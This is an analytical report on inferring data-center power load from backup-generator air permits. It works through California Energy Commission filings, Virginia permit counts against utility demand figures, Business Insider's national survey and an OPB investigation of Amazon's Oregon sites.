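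Great Oaks South has three extra life-safety generators of 0.5 megawatts each, and McLaren has three of 0.6. Including them raises the ratios only to 1.20 and 1.33.

The five ratios are fairly close together and average 1.23. They also agree with what operators told JLARC. Operators said spares make up 0 to 25% of backup capacity, which is equivalent to a ratio between 1 and 1.33, and all five sites fall in the upper part of that range.

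Redundancy at this scale seems to come in small groups, as it does at CA3. A site of about 40 generators with only two spares would have a ratio near 1.05, but each of these five sites has between five and eleven generators left over. If Virginia's large sites follow the same practice, "N+2" there probably describes each block rather than the whole campus, and a researcher who subtracted only two generators from a permit's total would overestimate the load.

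The Sequoia data center in Santa Clara has 54 diesel generators for a stated capacity of 96.5 megawatts, but the California Energy Commission project page doesn't give their individual ratings, so the ratio can't be calculated from that page. If Sequoia resembled the other five, its generators would be rated between about 2.1 and 2.3 megawatts each.

### Why the building's load sets the limit

All five sites in the table have more than 100 megawatts of generators, so none would qualify for the exemption if the California Energy Commission went by nameplate ratings. An appendix to the Commission's report on CA3 explains why the staff use the building's load instead.

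Staff began with the legal definition of a thermal power plant, which covers any generating facility of 50 megawatts or more that uses a source of thermal energy. Diesel engines use thermal energy, and staff counted the 44 generators as one plant because they share a site, an owner and utilities.

California has a rule for calculating a power plant's capacity that uses nameplate ratings among other factors. The rule covers only steam and combustion turbines, and staff concluded that it didn't apply to diesel generators. They also thought the nameplate total would be the wrong measure. An ordinary power plant feeds a grid that can take almost everything it produces, so its output is limited by its generators. CA3's generators can supply only the data center, not the grid, and their controls adjust output to match what the data center draws. Any excess could damage equipment or trip the breakers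 and cut the servers off from backup power.

The capacity of the building's electrical panels, breakers and cooling plant limits how much power the building can draw. Some of the cooling equipment is spare and can run only when a main unit fails. To exceed 96 megawatts, Vantage would have to install more servers, then add cooling, batteries and generators to support them. Staff considered that unlikely because it would amount to a redesign.

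The 96 megawatts is a worst case, with every server at full use on the hottest and most humid day of the year. Staff also expected that CA3 might take years to reach full load, since the load depends on when customers lease the space.

This engineering reasoning is persuasive and applies to backup generators in any state, because extra generators don't make a data center draw more power. The reasoning gives weaker support for the 96-megawatt figure, because staff relied on the design Vantage submitted, and Vantage needed a figure below 100 megawatts.

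### The 100-megawatt ceiling

The exemption gives applicants a reason to stay just under 100 megawatts, and most seem to. The Union of Concerned Scientists' fact sheet *Data Centers in California* (May 2026) counts 19 data centers between 50 and 100 megawatts that have applied to the Commission, 15 of them already approved. Their average peak demand is 92 megawatts. The organization thinks the exemption partly explains why no existing data center in the state uses 100 megawatts or more.

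Some applicants propose backup plants well below the exemption limit. CEQAnet's *SVY03A Data Center Campus* describes one of up to 67.2 megawatts. The bill text in LegiScan's *California 2023 SB1298 Amended* would have let the Commission exempt data-center backup plants of up to 150 megawatts, but the Commission's page for RB Inyokern, a 2026 case, still lists the limit as 100 megawatts.

The 100-megawatt ceiling could make some ratios in the table too high if applicants understate their loads to stay under it. If a company instead designs a smaller building, its stated load and ratio are accurate. But suppose a building with 120 megawatts of generators could draw 110 megawatts, and the company states 99. The true ratio would be 1.09, but the ratio calculated from the filing would be 1.21. A researcher who applied 1.21 to sites in other states would underestimate their loads by about 10%.

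CA3's substation is some evidence that Vantage has not greatly understated the site's load. It has two transformers rated at 100 megavolt-amperes each, and either one must be able to carry the whole site while the other is out of service. A transformer of that rating can deliver at most 100 megawatts, so Vantage could not plan for a much larger load without giving up that protection. RB Inyokern also plans two transformers with a top rating of 100 megavolt-amperes, configured for redundancy. These details also come from the applicants, but a utility has to connect the substation, and undersizing it to support a false number would be expensive.

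A bigger concern is that the ratios may not apply elsewhere. They come from only five filings, all from one state and all for sites between 92 and 99 megawatts. Virginia has campuses with more than twice as much generator capacity, and their operators may arrange spare generators differently.

### From facility load to IT load

The last step is to divide peak facility load by peak PUE, which removes the power for cooling, electrical losses and the rest of the building. CA3 is a good example because its filing also states the IT load, which readers can compare with the estimate.

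CA3 has 121 megawatts of generators and a peak facility load of 96 megawatts. Its IT load would be 80 megawatts at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 69 megawatts at 1.4. According to the filing, Vantage designed the building to provide 64 megawatts to IT equipment, so these estimates are 25% and 7% too high. A facility load of 96 megawatts and an IT load of 64 imply a peak PUE of 1.5.

Vantage Data Centers' *Santa Clara (CA3) Data Center*, the company's page for prospective customers, also lists 64 megawatts of critical IT load. The page isn't an independent source, but Vantage leases that capacity to customers and has little reason to advertise less than it can sell.

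A peak PUE of 1.5 is higher than the fleet averages of 1.1 to 1.4 that large companies report, partly because those averages include cooler days. The 96 megawatts may also include some design margin, which would make the implied PUE higher than the building would ever reach. This hardly affects the calculation, because operators size generators to the design maximum. Dividing that maximum by an annual average PUE will usually overstate the IT load.

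The estimate for RB Inyokern is rougher. About 70% of its generators would supply the critical IT load, and the rest would serve general facility loads, building systems and life safety. If the spares are spread evenly between the two groups, the IT load would be about 69 of the 99 megawatts, for a peak PUE of 1.43. With CA3 at 1.5, a range of 1.2 to 1.5 seems reasonable for a site whose cooling design is unknown, though buildings like these two are more likely to fall in the upper half.

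### The formula and its errors

The whole calculation is:

peak IT load = generator capacity ÷ (generator-to-load ratio × peak PUE)

The table applies it to CA3 as if the permit's list of generators were the only information available. It uses the range of ratios from the California filings, and excluding CA3 would not change that range.

| Step | Assumption | Result for CA3 | Stated in the filing |
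|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the nameplate ratings | 44 × 2.75 MW | 121 MW | 121 MW |
| Divide by the generator-to-load ratio | 1.18 to 1.31 | about 92 to 102 MW | 96 MW |
| Divide by peak PUE | 1.2 to 1.5 | about 62 to 85 MW | 64 MW |

Adding up the ratings should introduce almost no error if the permit is current and lists electrical output. Converting horsepower directly to kilowatts would overstate the total by about 10% for these engines, and counting a superseded permit could double the total.

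The generator-to-load ratio adds about 5% uncertainty either way if the site resembles the California ones, and peak PUE adds about 12%. Together, they imply that the IT load at such a site is between 51 and 71% of generator capacity. At CA3 it is 53%, so taking the full 121 megawatts as IT load would overstate it by 89%.

The range is much wider when the redundancy design is unknown. With ratios from 1.05 to 2, the same 121 megawatts could support an IT load from 40 to 96 megawatts. The formula also works only if the generators can carry the entire site. Where an operator backs up only part of the load, as at some AI data centers, the ratio can fall below 1 and the true IT load can be higher than any of these estimates.

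## Northern Virginia: adding up a region's permits

Outsiders usually can't check an estimate of one site's load against metered data. An estimate for a whole region is easier to check, because utilities know how much power their data-center customers draw and some of those totals become public. Virginia is a good test case because nearly all of its data centers have air permits, the state publishes the permits, and JLARC has reported a statewide figure for data-center load. In 2024 the total capacity of the permitted generators was roughly four times that load, which is far more than spare generators can explain.

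### How researchers compiled the permits

In January 2023, Virginia DEQ proposed an order that would have let data centers run their backup generators for longer between March and July, when it expected local strain on the grid. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a nonprofit that works to preserve the region's rural landscape, requested the air permits for the roughly 100 facilities the order would have covered. It counted 4,632 diesel generators with a combined capacity of 11.1 gigawatts and put them on a public map. The map's page, *Data Centers, Diesel Generators and Air Quality*, lists generators of 600 to 3,500 kilowatts each. Virginia DEQ narrowed the proposal to Loudoun County, then withdrew it in April 2023 after residents objected at a hearing.

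Virginia DEQ put its data-center air permits on a web page in November 2024. *Virginia environmental regulators make info on data center operations more publicly accessible* (Paullin, 2024) reports that the agency did this because requests for the permits took a lot of staff time and the files were too large to email. DEQ doesn't file permits by industry, so staff had to find each data center's permit individually. The page listed 177 permits on November 12, including 85 in Loudoun County, 34 in Fairfax County and 26 in Prince William County. Amazon held 42 of the 177 and Microsoft held 14.

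Virginia DEQ gave JLARC staff the numbers and capacities of the permitted generators directly. The staff used the permits, as of August 2024, to build an inventory of operating data centers. They looked up each permit's address in county property records to find the number, age and floor area of the buildings, then compared the results with company websites, the Piedmont Environmental Council's map and commercial trackers. They found about 150 sites with around 340 buildings. A few apparent data centers had no matching permit, so staff estimated their power capacity from floor area. Where the county had no floor area for a building, staff estimated the floor area from generator capacity.

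Sierra Club's *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs*, the most recent survey with a published average unit size, counts about 10,500 permitted generators statewide. They average 2,500 kilowatts each, which implies a total of about 26 gigawatts.

### Why the totals disagree

Several other figures have been published. Virginia DEQ estimated in 2023 that Loudoun County's data centers had 4,021 Tier 2 diesel generators and 130 Tier 4 ones. In a September 2025 email to the Chesapeake Bay Journal, which The BayNet also reported, the agency said it had issued permits for 5,447 generators in the county. Piedmont Environmental Council's *Proposed Increase to Data Center Diesel Generator Use*, a late-2025 appeal to supporters, gives separate counts for eastern Loudoun and the whole state. Blue Virginia's *VA DEQ pollution from data centers* (2026) gives a total for Northern Virginia. The highest statewide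 count is over 13,000. It appears in Bolthouse and Barber's *The Energy Infrastructure Impacts of Virginia’s Data Center Boom* (2026), a presentation by two Piedmont Environmental Council staff, and in Virginia Conservation Network's *Data Center Siting Transparency* (2026), which cites Virginia DEQ's records.

| Date | Area | Permitted generators | Generator capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
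| 2023 | Loudoun County | about 4,150 | not given | Virginia DEQ |
| 2023 | About 100 facilities in Northern Virginia | 4,632 | 11.1 GW | Piedmont Environmental Council |
| August 2024 | Virginia | about 8,000 | not given | JLARC |
| November 2024 | Virginia | not given | over 12 GW | Piedmont Environmental Council, quoted by Paullin |
| September 2025 | Loudoun County | 5,447 | over 13.6 GW | Virginia DEQ, quoted by The BayNet |
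| Late 2025 | Eastern Loudoun County | 4,700 | 12 GW | Piedmont Environmental Council |
| Late 2025 | Virginia | nearly 9,000 | not given | Piedmont Environmental Council |
| January 2026 | Northern Virginia | over 4,000 | over 11 GW | Blue Virginia |
| 2026 | Virginia | about 10,500 | about 26 GW (calculated) | Sierra Club |
| May 2026 | Virginia | over 13,000 | not given | Bolthouse and Barber |
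| August 2026 | Virginia | over 13,000 | not given | Virginia Conservation Network |

All of these are counts of permitted generators, not installed ones.

Some of the differences arise because the counts cover different areas. Loudoun County has about half of the state's data centers, so a statewide total should be about twice the county total. People also mix up the areas when they repeat a figure. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators* gives about 4,700 generators for Loudoun County, the same number the Piedmont Environmental Council gives for the eastern part alone. Virginia DEQ's figure for the whole county was already 5,447.

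Other differences come from old counts that stayed in use. Blue Virginia's January 2026 figure of about 4,000 generators in Northern Virginia is too low, since Loudoun County alone had 5,447 four months earlier, and it probably goes back to the 2023 survey. The statewide total of 12 gigawatts from November 2024 has a similar problem. Divided among JLARC's 8,000 generators, it gives an average of 1.5 megawatts each, but the 2023 survey found an average of 2.4. Paullin notes that the council had last updated its map in 2023.

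The increase from nearly 9,000 generators in late 2025 to over 13,000 in May 2026 is also too fast to come entirely from new permits. Virginia DEQ's current list has 29 rows dated between January and May 2026, some of them amendments to older permits, and each would have had to add about 140 generators to account for the increase. The rush of applications in 2026 explains some of it, but the 9,000 figure was probably already out of date when people were quoting it.

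The two averages are also consistent once JLARC's is converted to a per-building figure. JLARC's average is 54 generators per site and the Sierra Club's is around 20 per data center, but JLARC's sites often have several buildings. Dividing JLARC's 8,000 generators by 340 buildings gives about 24 per building, close to the Sierra Club's average.

A tax proposal gives a rough check on the capacity total. In June 2026, Virginia's Senate finance committee proposed an annual fee on data centers' generators. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) reports a rate of $35 to $45 per kilowatt, depending on emission standards, and expected revenue of $1.2 billion in the first full year. Together, these figures imply between 27 and 34 gigawatts of generators. According to WYDaily (2026), the top rate applied to every permitted kilowatt of Tier 1 and Tier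 2 generators. Nearly all of Virginia's generators are Tier 2, so the committee's staff probably assumed about 27 gigawatts, close to the Sierra Club's 26. This is less than the 32.5 gigawatts that 13,000 generators would total at 2.5 megawatts each, but the staff may have used an earlier count or expected some operators to avoid the fee.

### Comparing generators with demand

JLARC reports that Virginia's data centers use about 5,050 megawatts, which is the best public figure for their load. It comes from an August 2023 forecast of 2024 peak load by Dominion Energy (the state's largest utility) and three electric cooperatives, including the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative (NOVEC).

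For a separate forecast of long-term demand, researchers at the University of Virginia collected metered data on past electricity sales to data centers from Dominion, NOVEC and the Mecklenburg cooperative. JLARC points out that a forecast built on actual sales is not distorted by developers who request more power than they will need. Utilities also have to plan for their peak, so the 5,050-megawatt figure is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of two.

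At 2.5 megawatts each, the 8,000 generators in JLARC's report had a total capacity of 20 gigawatts, which gives a generator-to-load ratio of about 4. Using the 2023 survey's average of 2.4 megawatts would lower the ratio to 3.8.

| Area and date | Generator capacity | Data-center load | Generator-to-load ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudoun County, 2023 permits and 2024 load | about 10 GW | about 2.5 GW | about 4 |
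| Virginia, 2024 | about 20 GW | about 5.05 GW | about 4 |
| Loudoun County, 2025 | 13.6 GW | about 2.75 GW | about 5 |
| Virginia, 2026 permits and 2025 load | 26 to 33 GW | about 5.5 GW | about 5 to 6 |

The Loudoun loads are half of the statewide figures, because JLARC estimates that the county has about half of the state's industry by number of sites, floor area and estimated energy use. The energy estimate may depend partly on generator capacity, which would make the comparison somewhat circular, but the floor-area share mostly avoids that problem.

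Bolthouse and Barber took the 5.5-gigawatt figure from three commercial trackers of the data-center market. If the figure covers only IT load, and peak PUE averages 1.3, the facility load would be about 7.2 gigawatts and the last ratio would fall to between 3.7 and 4.5, still much higher than the 1.2 to 1.3 in the California filings.

Annual electricity use supports a load of that size. Data centers used about 31% of Virginia's electricity in 2025 (Shah 2026, *Data Centers Use 31% of Virginia’s Electricity*). If the state used 140 terawatt-hours, an assumed round figure, the data centers drew about 5 gigawatts on average, and their peak must have been higher. The ratio of the Sierra Club's 26 gigawatts to peak load would then be at most a little over 5.

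Comparisons with household use are too imprecise for this purpose. *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia's data centers use* (Hafner, 2026) reports that the state's major data centers consume enough electricity for roughly 2 million homes. At JLARC's figure of 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month for a typical residential customer, 2 million homes draw an average of 2.7 gigawatts. Yet JLARC also describes 5.05 gigawatts, almost twice as much, as roughly the needs of 2 million households.

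Shah reports that Virginia has taxed data centers' electricity since July 2026. To collect the tax, the state presumably needs a record of how much they use. If it published the total, researchers could compare permits directly with metered use.

Dominion has contracts with data centers for 51 gigawatts, according to the Virginia Conservation Network, which thinks the utility would need decades to supply it. News From The States' *Data centers want to build their own gas turbines* (2026) gives an estimate of 70 gigawatts for projects waiting on Dominion. At a ratio of 1.23, the average in the California filings, the generators permitted in 2026 could back up a load of 21 to 26 gigawatts. Permitted capacity is therefore several times the current load but only about half of what Dominion has under contract. Operators have to choose specific engines to apply for a permit, so permits probably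 follow construction more closely than contracts do.

### Where the extra capacity is

Applying the California ratios to Virginia's 20 gigawatts in 2024 would give a peak load of 15 to 17 gigawatts, about three times the actual peak. The method estimates the design load, which can be much larger than the current load in a region that is growing quickly.

JLARC's report allows a rough breakdown of the 20 gigawatts. It cites a 2024 market survey that found 1,500 megawatts of data-center capacity under construction in Virginia and another 2,900 megawatts at earlier stages.

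| Use of the generators, 2024 | Capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying the existing load | 5.05 GW | Utilities' forecast of peak load |
| Spares for the existing load | about 1.2 GW | Ratio of 1.23, from the California filings |
| Unbuilt capacity, including its spares | about 1.8 to 5.4 GW | 1.5 to 4.4 GW in development, at the same ratio |
| Remainder | about 8 to 12 GW | 20 GW less the rows above |

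The upper figure for unbuilt capacity assumes that every planned project already had its permit, which is unlikely. Some of those projects were on new land, but JLARC's average of 54 generators per site implies that nearly all of its 8,000 generators were at the 150 sites already operating. The unbuilt capacity in this total is therefore mostly in extra buildings on existing campuses, and is probably closer to the lower figure.

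Spare generators can't account for much of the remainder. The highest share of spares that operators reported was a quarter of capacity. At that share, spares would make up 5 gigawatts, leaving 15 for a load of 5. Even if every operator had fully duplicated its generators, the existing load would need only 10 gigawatts. Redundancy, which Blue Virginia gives as the reason for the excess of generators over load, explains only a fairly small part of it.

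Part-filled buildings, whose generators are sized for a load that may be years away, are the most likely explanation for most of the remainder. The 20 Bay Area data centers whose records California collected ran their generators at about 35% of rated capacity during outages. At the same ratio, the 5.05-gigawatt load of Virginia's existing buildings would correspond to 14.4 gigawatts of generators. That is about 8 gigawatts more than the first two rows of the table, enough to account for most of the remainder. The comparison is rough, because the Bay Area figure is an average over many hours and Virginia's is a peak, but it shows that a very large gap can exist without anything odd in the permits.

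Double counting probably matters less. JLARC received its totals from Virginia DEQ by site, which should have prevented most of it. Someone who adds up every permit on the public list is more likely to double count, because 11 of the 195 rows are extra permits for registration numbers already listed. If each of the 11 repeated as many generators as the second permit for Digital Loudoun Parkway Center does, the total would be about 3 gigawatts too high. The error is probably smaller, since several of the extra permits are for modest sites such as Visa's and The Aerospace Corporation's.

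The agency's totals may also include equipment that isn't backup. Virginia DEQ told the Chesapeake Bay Journal that its database doesn't separate generators by fuel, so the 13.6 gigawatts for Loudoun County could include gas turbines that supply everyday power, such as those at Vantage's VA2. JLARC found only one site in the state that relied on its own generation for a substantial share of its energy, so any such turbines would change the total very little.

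Since 2024, unbuilt capacity has almost certainly become a bigger part of the gap. JLARC's inventory, based on permits as of August 2024, came to 63 million square feet of data-center space. Bolthouse and Barber give about 70 million for spring 2026, including buildings under construction, which is 11% more. The two load figures, 5,050 and 5,500 megawatts, differ by 9%. The count of permitted generators rose by more than 60% over roughly the same period. The sources differ and the growth rates are approximate, but operators can't have installed 5,000 more generators for so little additional floor space. Most of those generators must be for buildings that don't yet exist. Bolthouse and Barber report another 285 million square feet approved or in the pipeline.

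The ratio for Virginia is therefore a poor correction factor for any single site. Dividing generator capacity by 4 would underestimate the load of a full, finished data center by about two-thirds, and dividing by 1.23 would greatly overestimate the load of a half-built campus. The permit's age helps a researcher choose between these divisors. On the current list, 78 of the 195 rows date from 2025 or 2026. Many of these are amendments to permits for working sites, but they are still the rows most likely to include uninstalled generators.

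### What emissions reports add

Virginia's data centers also report their generators' actual emissions to the state. In 2023, these were 7% of what the permits allowed, and JLARC found that most came from maintenance testing. Operators typically test each generator for 10 to 30 minutes a month and once a year for one to four hours, a total of 3 to 10 hours a year. Most operators told JLARC that they had no more than two minor outages per site in two years, nearly all lasting between one and five hours.

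The 7% is a share of permitted emissions, although the Piedmont Environmental Council's appeal describes data centers as using 7% of their "permitted capacity". It depends on how long the generators ran and isn't directly related to how much of their output the site needs. In a year without outages, a data center at full load and an empty one that tested the same generators would both report very low emissions.

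Emissions help confirm that many of the permitted generators exist. JLARC estimates that Northern Virginia's data centers could emit just over 9,000 tons of nitrogen oxides if they all reached their annual limits. If actual emissions in 2023 were 7% of that total there too, they were about 630 tons. At Virginia DEQ's typical rate of 18 pounds per megawatt-hour, the generators would have produced about 70,000 megawatt-hours. That is the output of 7 gigawatts of generators running at full power for 10 hours each, or 23 gigawatts running for 3 hours each. The 11.1 gigawatts in the Piedmont Environmental Council's survey is within this range, which is too wide to show what share of the permitted generators was in place. But the emissions would be hard to explain if only 2 or 3 gigawatts existed.

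Pitt, Suen and Plisko (2026) made the most detailed use of these records in *Localized Air Pollution Impacts from Data Centers in Northern Virginia*. They mapped permitted and actual emissions from 138 data centers to estimate how much pollution reached each neighborhood. In some neighborhoods near clusters of data centers, exposure was already comparable to or higher than exposure from Dominion's Possum Point power station. Exposure was related to income and education, but not to race.

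Virginia Commonwealth University, where the three researchers work, reports that the region's actual emissions were about 4 to 7% of permitted emissions, depending on the pollutant, and that some sites reached 30% or more. The high percentages at those sites may reflect long outages, frequent testing or unusually low limits. The university also says that most data centers run their generators about 5% of the time. That would be 438 hours a year, far more than testing and short outages require, so the 5% is probably also a share of permitted emissions.

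VCU and JLARC both measured growth in emissions since 2015, and they agree on two of the three pollutants. Nitrogen oxides roughly doubled by 2023, and carbon monoxide roughly tripled. For fine particles, VCU found an increase of 139%, to about 2.4 times the 2015 level, while JLARC reported five times the 2015 level. The growth in the first two pollutants is consistent with operators installing and testing many more generators. It can't be converted into growth in load, because emissions also depend on outages, testing schedules and how clean the new engines are.

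Permitted emissions are useful for estimating how bad pollution could get during a long regional outage. The Sierra Club's survey found that Virginia's permits allow nearly 13,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, including 4,200 tons for Amazon in Northern Virginia. The Washington Post also used emissions permits for its reporting in 2026. In Axios' *New reports raise pollution questions about Virginia data centers* (2026), Virginia DEQ responded that it can only issue permits that comply with state and federal rules, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, cited JLARC's finding that backup generators contribute relatively little to regional air pollution. Neither disputed the number of generators.

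Emissions could also be used to estimate load, but only during a long outage. In the summer of 2025, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, and the data centers it served ran on backup power for several days, according to The BayNet. Over that much time, the fuel a site burned would depend mainly on how much power it drew, so its daily fuel log could give a fair estimate of average load. The annual emissions total would give a less precise estimate because it would also include a year of testing.

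## Nationwide and state estimates by journalists

Virginia posts its data-center permits online, but many states don't, so a national count requires asking each state for its files. Reporters at Business Insider did this for a series they published in 2025 and updated in June 2026. They estimated the electricity use of data centers across the country with a method taken from the Piedmont Environmental Council's work in Virginia. Their totals can be compared with a federal estimate that doesn't rely on permits.

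### How Business Insider compiled its survey

Business Insider reporters asked all 50 states and Washington, DC for the air permits that regulate backup generators at data centers, according to *US Data Center Power Use Set to Jump 50%*. They searched by the federal industry codes that regulators assign to permitted sites, then removed sites that were not data centers.

Industry codes identify data centers only loosely. Meta says that some of the 38 sites listed under its name are offices, and that it has 28 data centers in the US. Business Insider kept the offices because their permits had data-center codes and an office may have generators for a few servers. It estimates that the offices account for 0.2% of Meta's data-center power use, so including them changes the number of sites far more than the total power use.

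Next, the reporters traced each permit holder to its parent company, since developers often apply through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. A permit in Mesa, Arizona, for instance, belongs to Platypus Development LLC, which the reporters linked to Apple through a securities filing. marksblogg's *American Data Centers* (2025), a programmer's analysis of the data behind Business Insider's map, counts 177 sites for Amazon, 70 for Digital Realty and 53 for Equinix.

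Finally, the reporters added up the generator ratings at each site to estimate the site's electricity use. They assumed that peak load was 50 to 80% of generator capacity and that average load was half of the peak. A site with 100 megawatts of generators would have a peak load of 50 to 80 megawatts and an average load of 25 to 40 megawatts. Over a year, it would use about 219,000 to 350,000 megawatt-hours.

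The data file labels the lower estimate "2n" and the higher one "n+1". The lower estimate's 50% is the limit for a fully duplicated (2N) design, and the higher estimate's 80% matches a design with one spare in every group of five generators, as in CA3's data halls.

### Working back to generator capacity

The 2025 survey found 1,240 data centers and estimated that they would use 149.6 to 239.3 terawatt-hours a year. The 2026 update added 176 data centers, in 34 states, that received their first permits in 2025, more than in any other year since the first such permit in 1976. The estimate rose by half, to between 224.3 and 358.8 terawatt-hours a year. Business Insider's *See if there's a data center near you with our new interactive tracker* (2026) maps all 1,416 sites, in 45 states and Washington, DC, with new clusters in West Texas, outside Cheyenne, Wyoming, and in rural Wisconsin.

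These electricity estimates imply a total generator capacity, which can be found by reversing the calculation:

generator capacity = annual electricity use ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.5 × peak load as a share of generator capacity)

The low estimate from 2025, 149.6 terawatt-hours, equals an average load of 17.1 gigawatts. Dividing that by 0.5 and again by 0.5 gives 68 gigawatts of generator capacity. The high estimate equals an average load of 27.3 gigawatts, and dividing that by 0.5 and then by 0.8 also gives 68 gigawatts. The same calculation for the 2026 update gives 102 gigawatts for both the low and high estimates.

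| | 2025 survey | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 1,240 | 1,416 |
| Estimated electricity use per year | 149.6 to 239.3 TWh | 224.3 to 358.8 TWh |
| Implied generator capacity | about 68 GW | about 102 GW |
| Implied peak load | 34 to 55 GW | 51 to 82 GW |

The width of each range comes entirely from the 50 to 80% assumption, so the high estimate is 1.6 times the low one in both years. The ranges don't account for missing permits, errors in the ratings, or average load being more or less than half of the peak. Guidi and colleagues tried average loads from 48 to 70% of capacity. Using their percentages instead of the fixed 50% would widen the 2026 range to between 215 and 502 terawatt-hours.

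The implied capacities also show how much larger the new projects are. The number of sites grew by 14% in a year, but generator capacity grew by 50%, or 34 gigawatts. If all the added capacity were at the 176 new sites, they would average about 194 megawatts each, compared with 55 for the sites in the earlier survey. Some of it was probably at existing campuses, so 194 is an upper limit. But the new sites would be no larger on average than the old ones only if existing sites had increased their generator capacity by more than a third in one year.

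Better Data Center Project's *Diesel Generators at Data Centers*, a report by a policy group, estimates that US data centers had 55 gigawatts of diesel generators in 2024, up from 20 in 2018. Business Insider's total of 68 gigawatts is about a quarter higher. The policy group may have calculated its figures from electricity use rather than counting generators independently, because its electricity figures of 76 terawatt-hours for 2018 and about 200 for 2024 are both close to 3.7 terawatt-hours per gigawatt of generators.

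### Testing the assumptions

The five California filings support the upper end of Business Insider's range. Their stated maximum loads were 76 to 85% of generator capacity, well above the 50% expected at a site that duplicates all its generators. Some smaller operators may do that, but Business Insider attributes the vast majority of power use to sites of 40 megawatts or more, where sharing spares is cheaper. At the average ratio in these filings, 102 gigawatts of generators would back up a peak load of about 83 gigawatts.

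There is less evidence that average load is half of the peak. In the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) put average use at around 50% of the grid connection capacity that data centers request, but warn that this share is not well documented. Requested capacity includes a design margin above the site's needs, so average load is probably a little more than half of the actual peak.

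Business Insider combines the two assumptions to estimate that average load is 25 to 40% of generator capacity. The Bay Area outage records show about 35%, which is within that range. They are the closest thing to a direct measurement, though cooling loads were probably high at the time.

Readers can check the national totals against the Berkeley study. In it, Smith and colleagues start from shipments of servers and chips, estimate how much power each type draws, and add cooling and other building loads. They estimate that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024. They project growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which gives about 234 and 302 terawatt-hours, and they expect 464 terawatt-hours in 2028.

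The midpoint of Business Insider's first range, 194 terawatt-hours, is almost identical to the federal estimate for 2024. The match is less impressive than it looks because the federal estimate is for the electricity data centers used that year, whereas Business Insider estimated what all permitted data centers would use once they were running.

The 2026 update's low estimate of 224 terawatt-hours includes sites that haven't opened, yet it is less than data centers already used in 2025, according to the Berkeley study. It is therefore almost certainly too low for the country as a whole. The federal projection would reach the high estimate of 359 terawatt-hours in about 2027, which is plausible because operators get their permits before they build.

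In Virginia, by contrast, the method overestimates current electricity use. The Better Data Center Project counts 27 gigawatts of generators permitted there by the end of 2025. Under Business Insider's assumptions, that implies 59 to 95 terawatt-hours a year, but Virginia's data centers used about 43 in 2025, if the state's total was 140. Even the low estimate is more than a third too high, because many of the permitted generators are for buildings that are empty, partly filled or not yet built.

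If the same is true in other fast-growing states, the national total should also be well above current use. It isn't, which suggests that the survey misses a good deal of load elsewhere. Some companies had their generator lists withheld, some states don't require individual permits, and many small server rooms have too few generators to need a permit. The federal model probably includes most of those servers because it starts from shipments. So the national totals may look reasonable partly because uninstalled generators and missing sites offset each other.

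### What the companies disputed

Permits rarely identify the spare generators, so a single electricity estimate would hide real uncertainty. Amazon called the method misleading because it produces a range of estimates, but the published range is already too narrow. Amazon knows how many of its generators are spares and could narrow the range for its own sites by disclosing the number.

QTS, a large data-center operator, said it currently uses less electricity than Business Insider estimated because the estimates project future use. The comparison with Virginia's actual demand strongly supports QTS. Business Insider itself presents its figures as what the sites would use if they all came online. For example, it expects the QTS campus outside Eagle Mountain, Utah, to use 1.9 to 3 terawatt-hours a year when complete, which implies about 860 megawatts of generators. QTS's objection is a good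 reason not to treat this estimate as the campus's present load, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

Microsoft responded that it works with utilities to plan its energy use and invests in the grid so that new data centers don't take power from local customers or raise their prices. This has no bearing on whether the estimates are accurate.

Equinix said it had 79 US data centers built or under construction at the end of 2025, and the reporters had found permits for 56. Some of the other 23 may share a permit with a neighboring building, in which case their generators are already in the total, but others may be missing. Business Insider says its total is certainly an undercount because some developers who build their own power plants install no backup generators. The survey omits two Meta data centers for that reason.

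### Amazon's generators in eastern Oregon

A survey of a smaller area lets a reporter check each permit more closely. In July 2026, Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB) published an investigation of 14 Amazon data centers along a 30-mile stretch of the Columbia River, around Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla. OPB wanted to estimate how much pollution their generators would emit if the whole area lost power.

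Ehrlich (2026) used permits issued by the state's Department of Environmental Quality to build a database of every generator at the 14 sites, as she explains in *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators*. The generators' ratings total about 3,700 megawatts, an average of 264 megawatts per site. Four of the sites have some cleaner Tier 4 generators, which she left out of the pollution calculation.

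Ehrlich sent her early calculations to Amazon, which replied that its own numbers were significantly lower but didn't explain why. She found an error while checking her work, but doesn't say what it was or whether it explained the difference. She kept sending Amazon revised figures, and the company didn't challenge the math in the final version. This is some reassurance about the database, since Amazon has its own list of generators and had a reason to point out mistakes.

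An Amazon spokesperson disputed the blackout scenario in *Why data centers pose an outsized threat to Eastern Oregon's air quality* (Ehrlich, 2026), saying that the local utility had never lost power across its whole territory in 89 years. Two weeks later, a wildfire caused a neighboring utility to lose power across its whole territory for about an hour. Amazon's objection concerns how likely a blackout is, so it doesn't affect the generator count.

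Ehrlich gave her data to the Better Data Center Project and Uptime Institute, a consultancy for data-center operators, which worked out a range of scenarios. They considered how much power the sites actually need, how many generators would have to run, and how much each would supply. OPB published a figure from the low end of the range, about 9 tons of nitrogen oxides an hour, which doesn't assume that every generator would run at full output.

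The low scenario's 9 US tons an hour corresponds to roughly 1,000 megawatts of output at Virginia DEQ's typical rate of 18 pounds per megawatt-hour for Tier 2 engines. Under Business Insider's assumptions, the same 3,700 megawatts of generators would have a peak load of 1,850 to 2,960 megawatts and an average load of 925 to 1,480. The low scenario is close to the bottom of that average range and far below the peak range. Its true load would be somewhat higher, because the calculation excludes the Tier 4 engines.

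Oregon's regulator has since published its own totals. *Data Center Air Quality Permitting* (Loyd, 2026), a presentation by one of the agency's managers, reports 2,482 large generators at 39 data-center campuses, with a combined capacity of 6,328 megawatts. The generators average 2.5 megawatts, much like Virginia's. The presentation lists 16 campuses around Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla, two more than OPB examined, and at least one data center in the area has an owner other than Amazon. If OPB's total is right, Amazon's 14 sites have nearly 60% of the state's data-center generator capacity.

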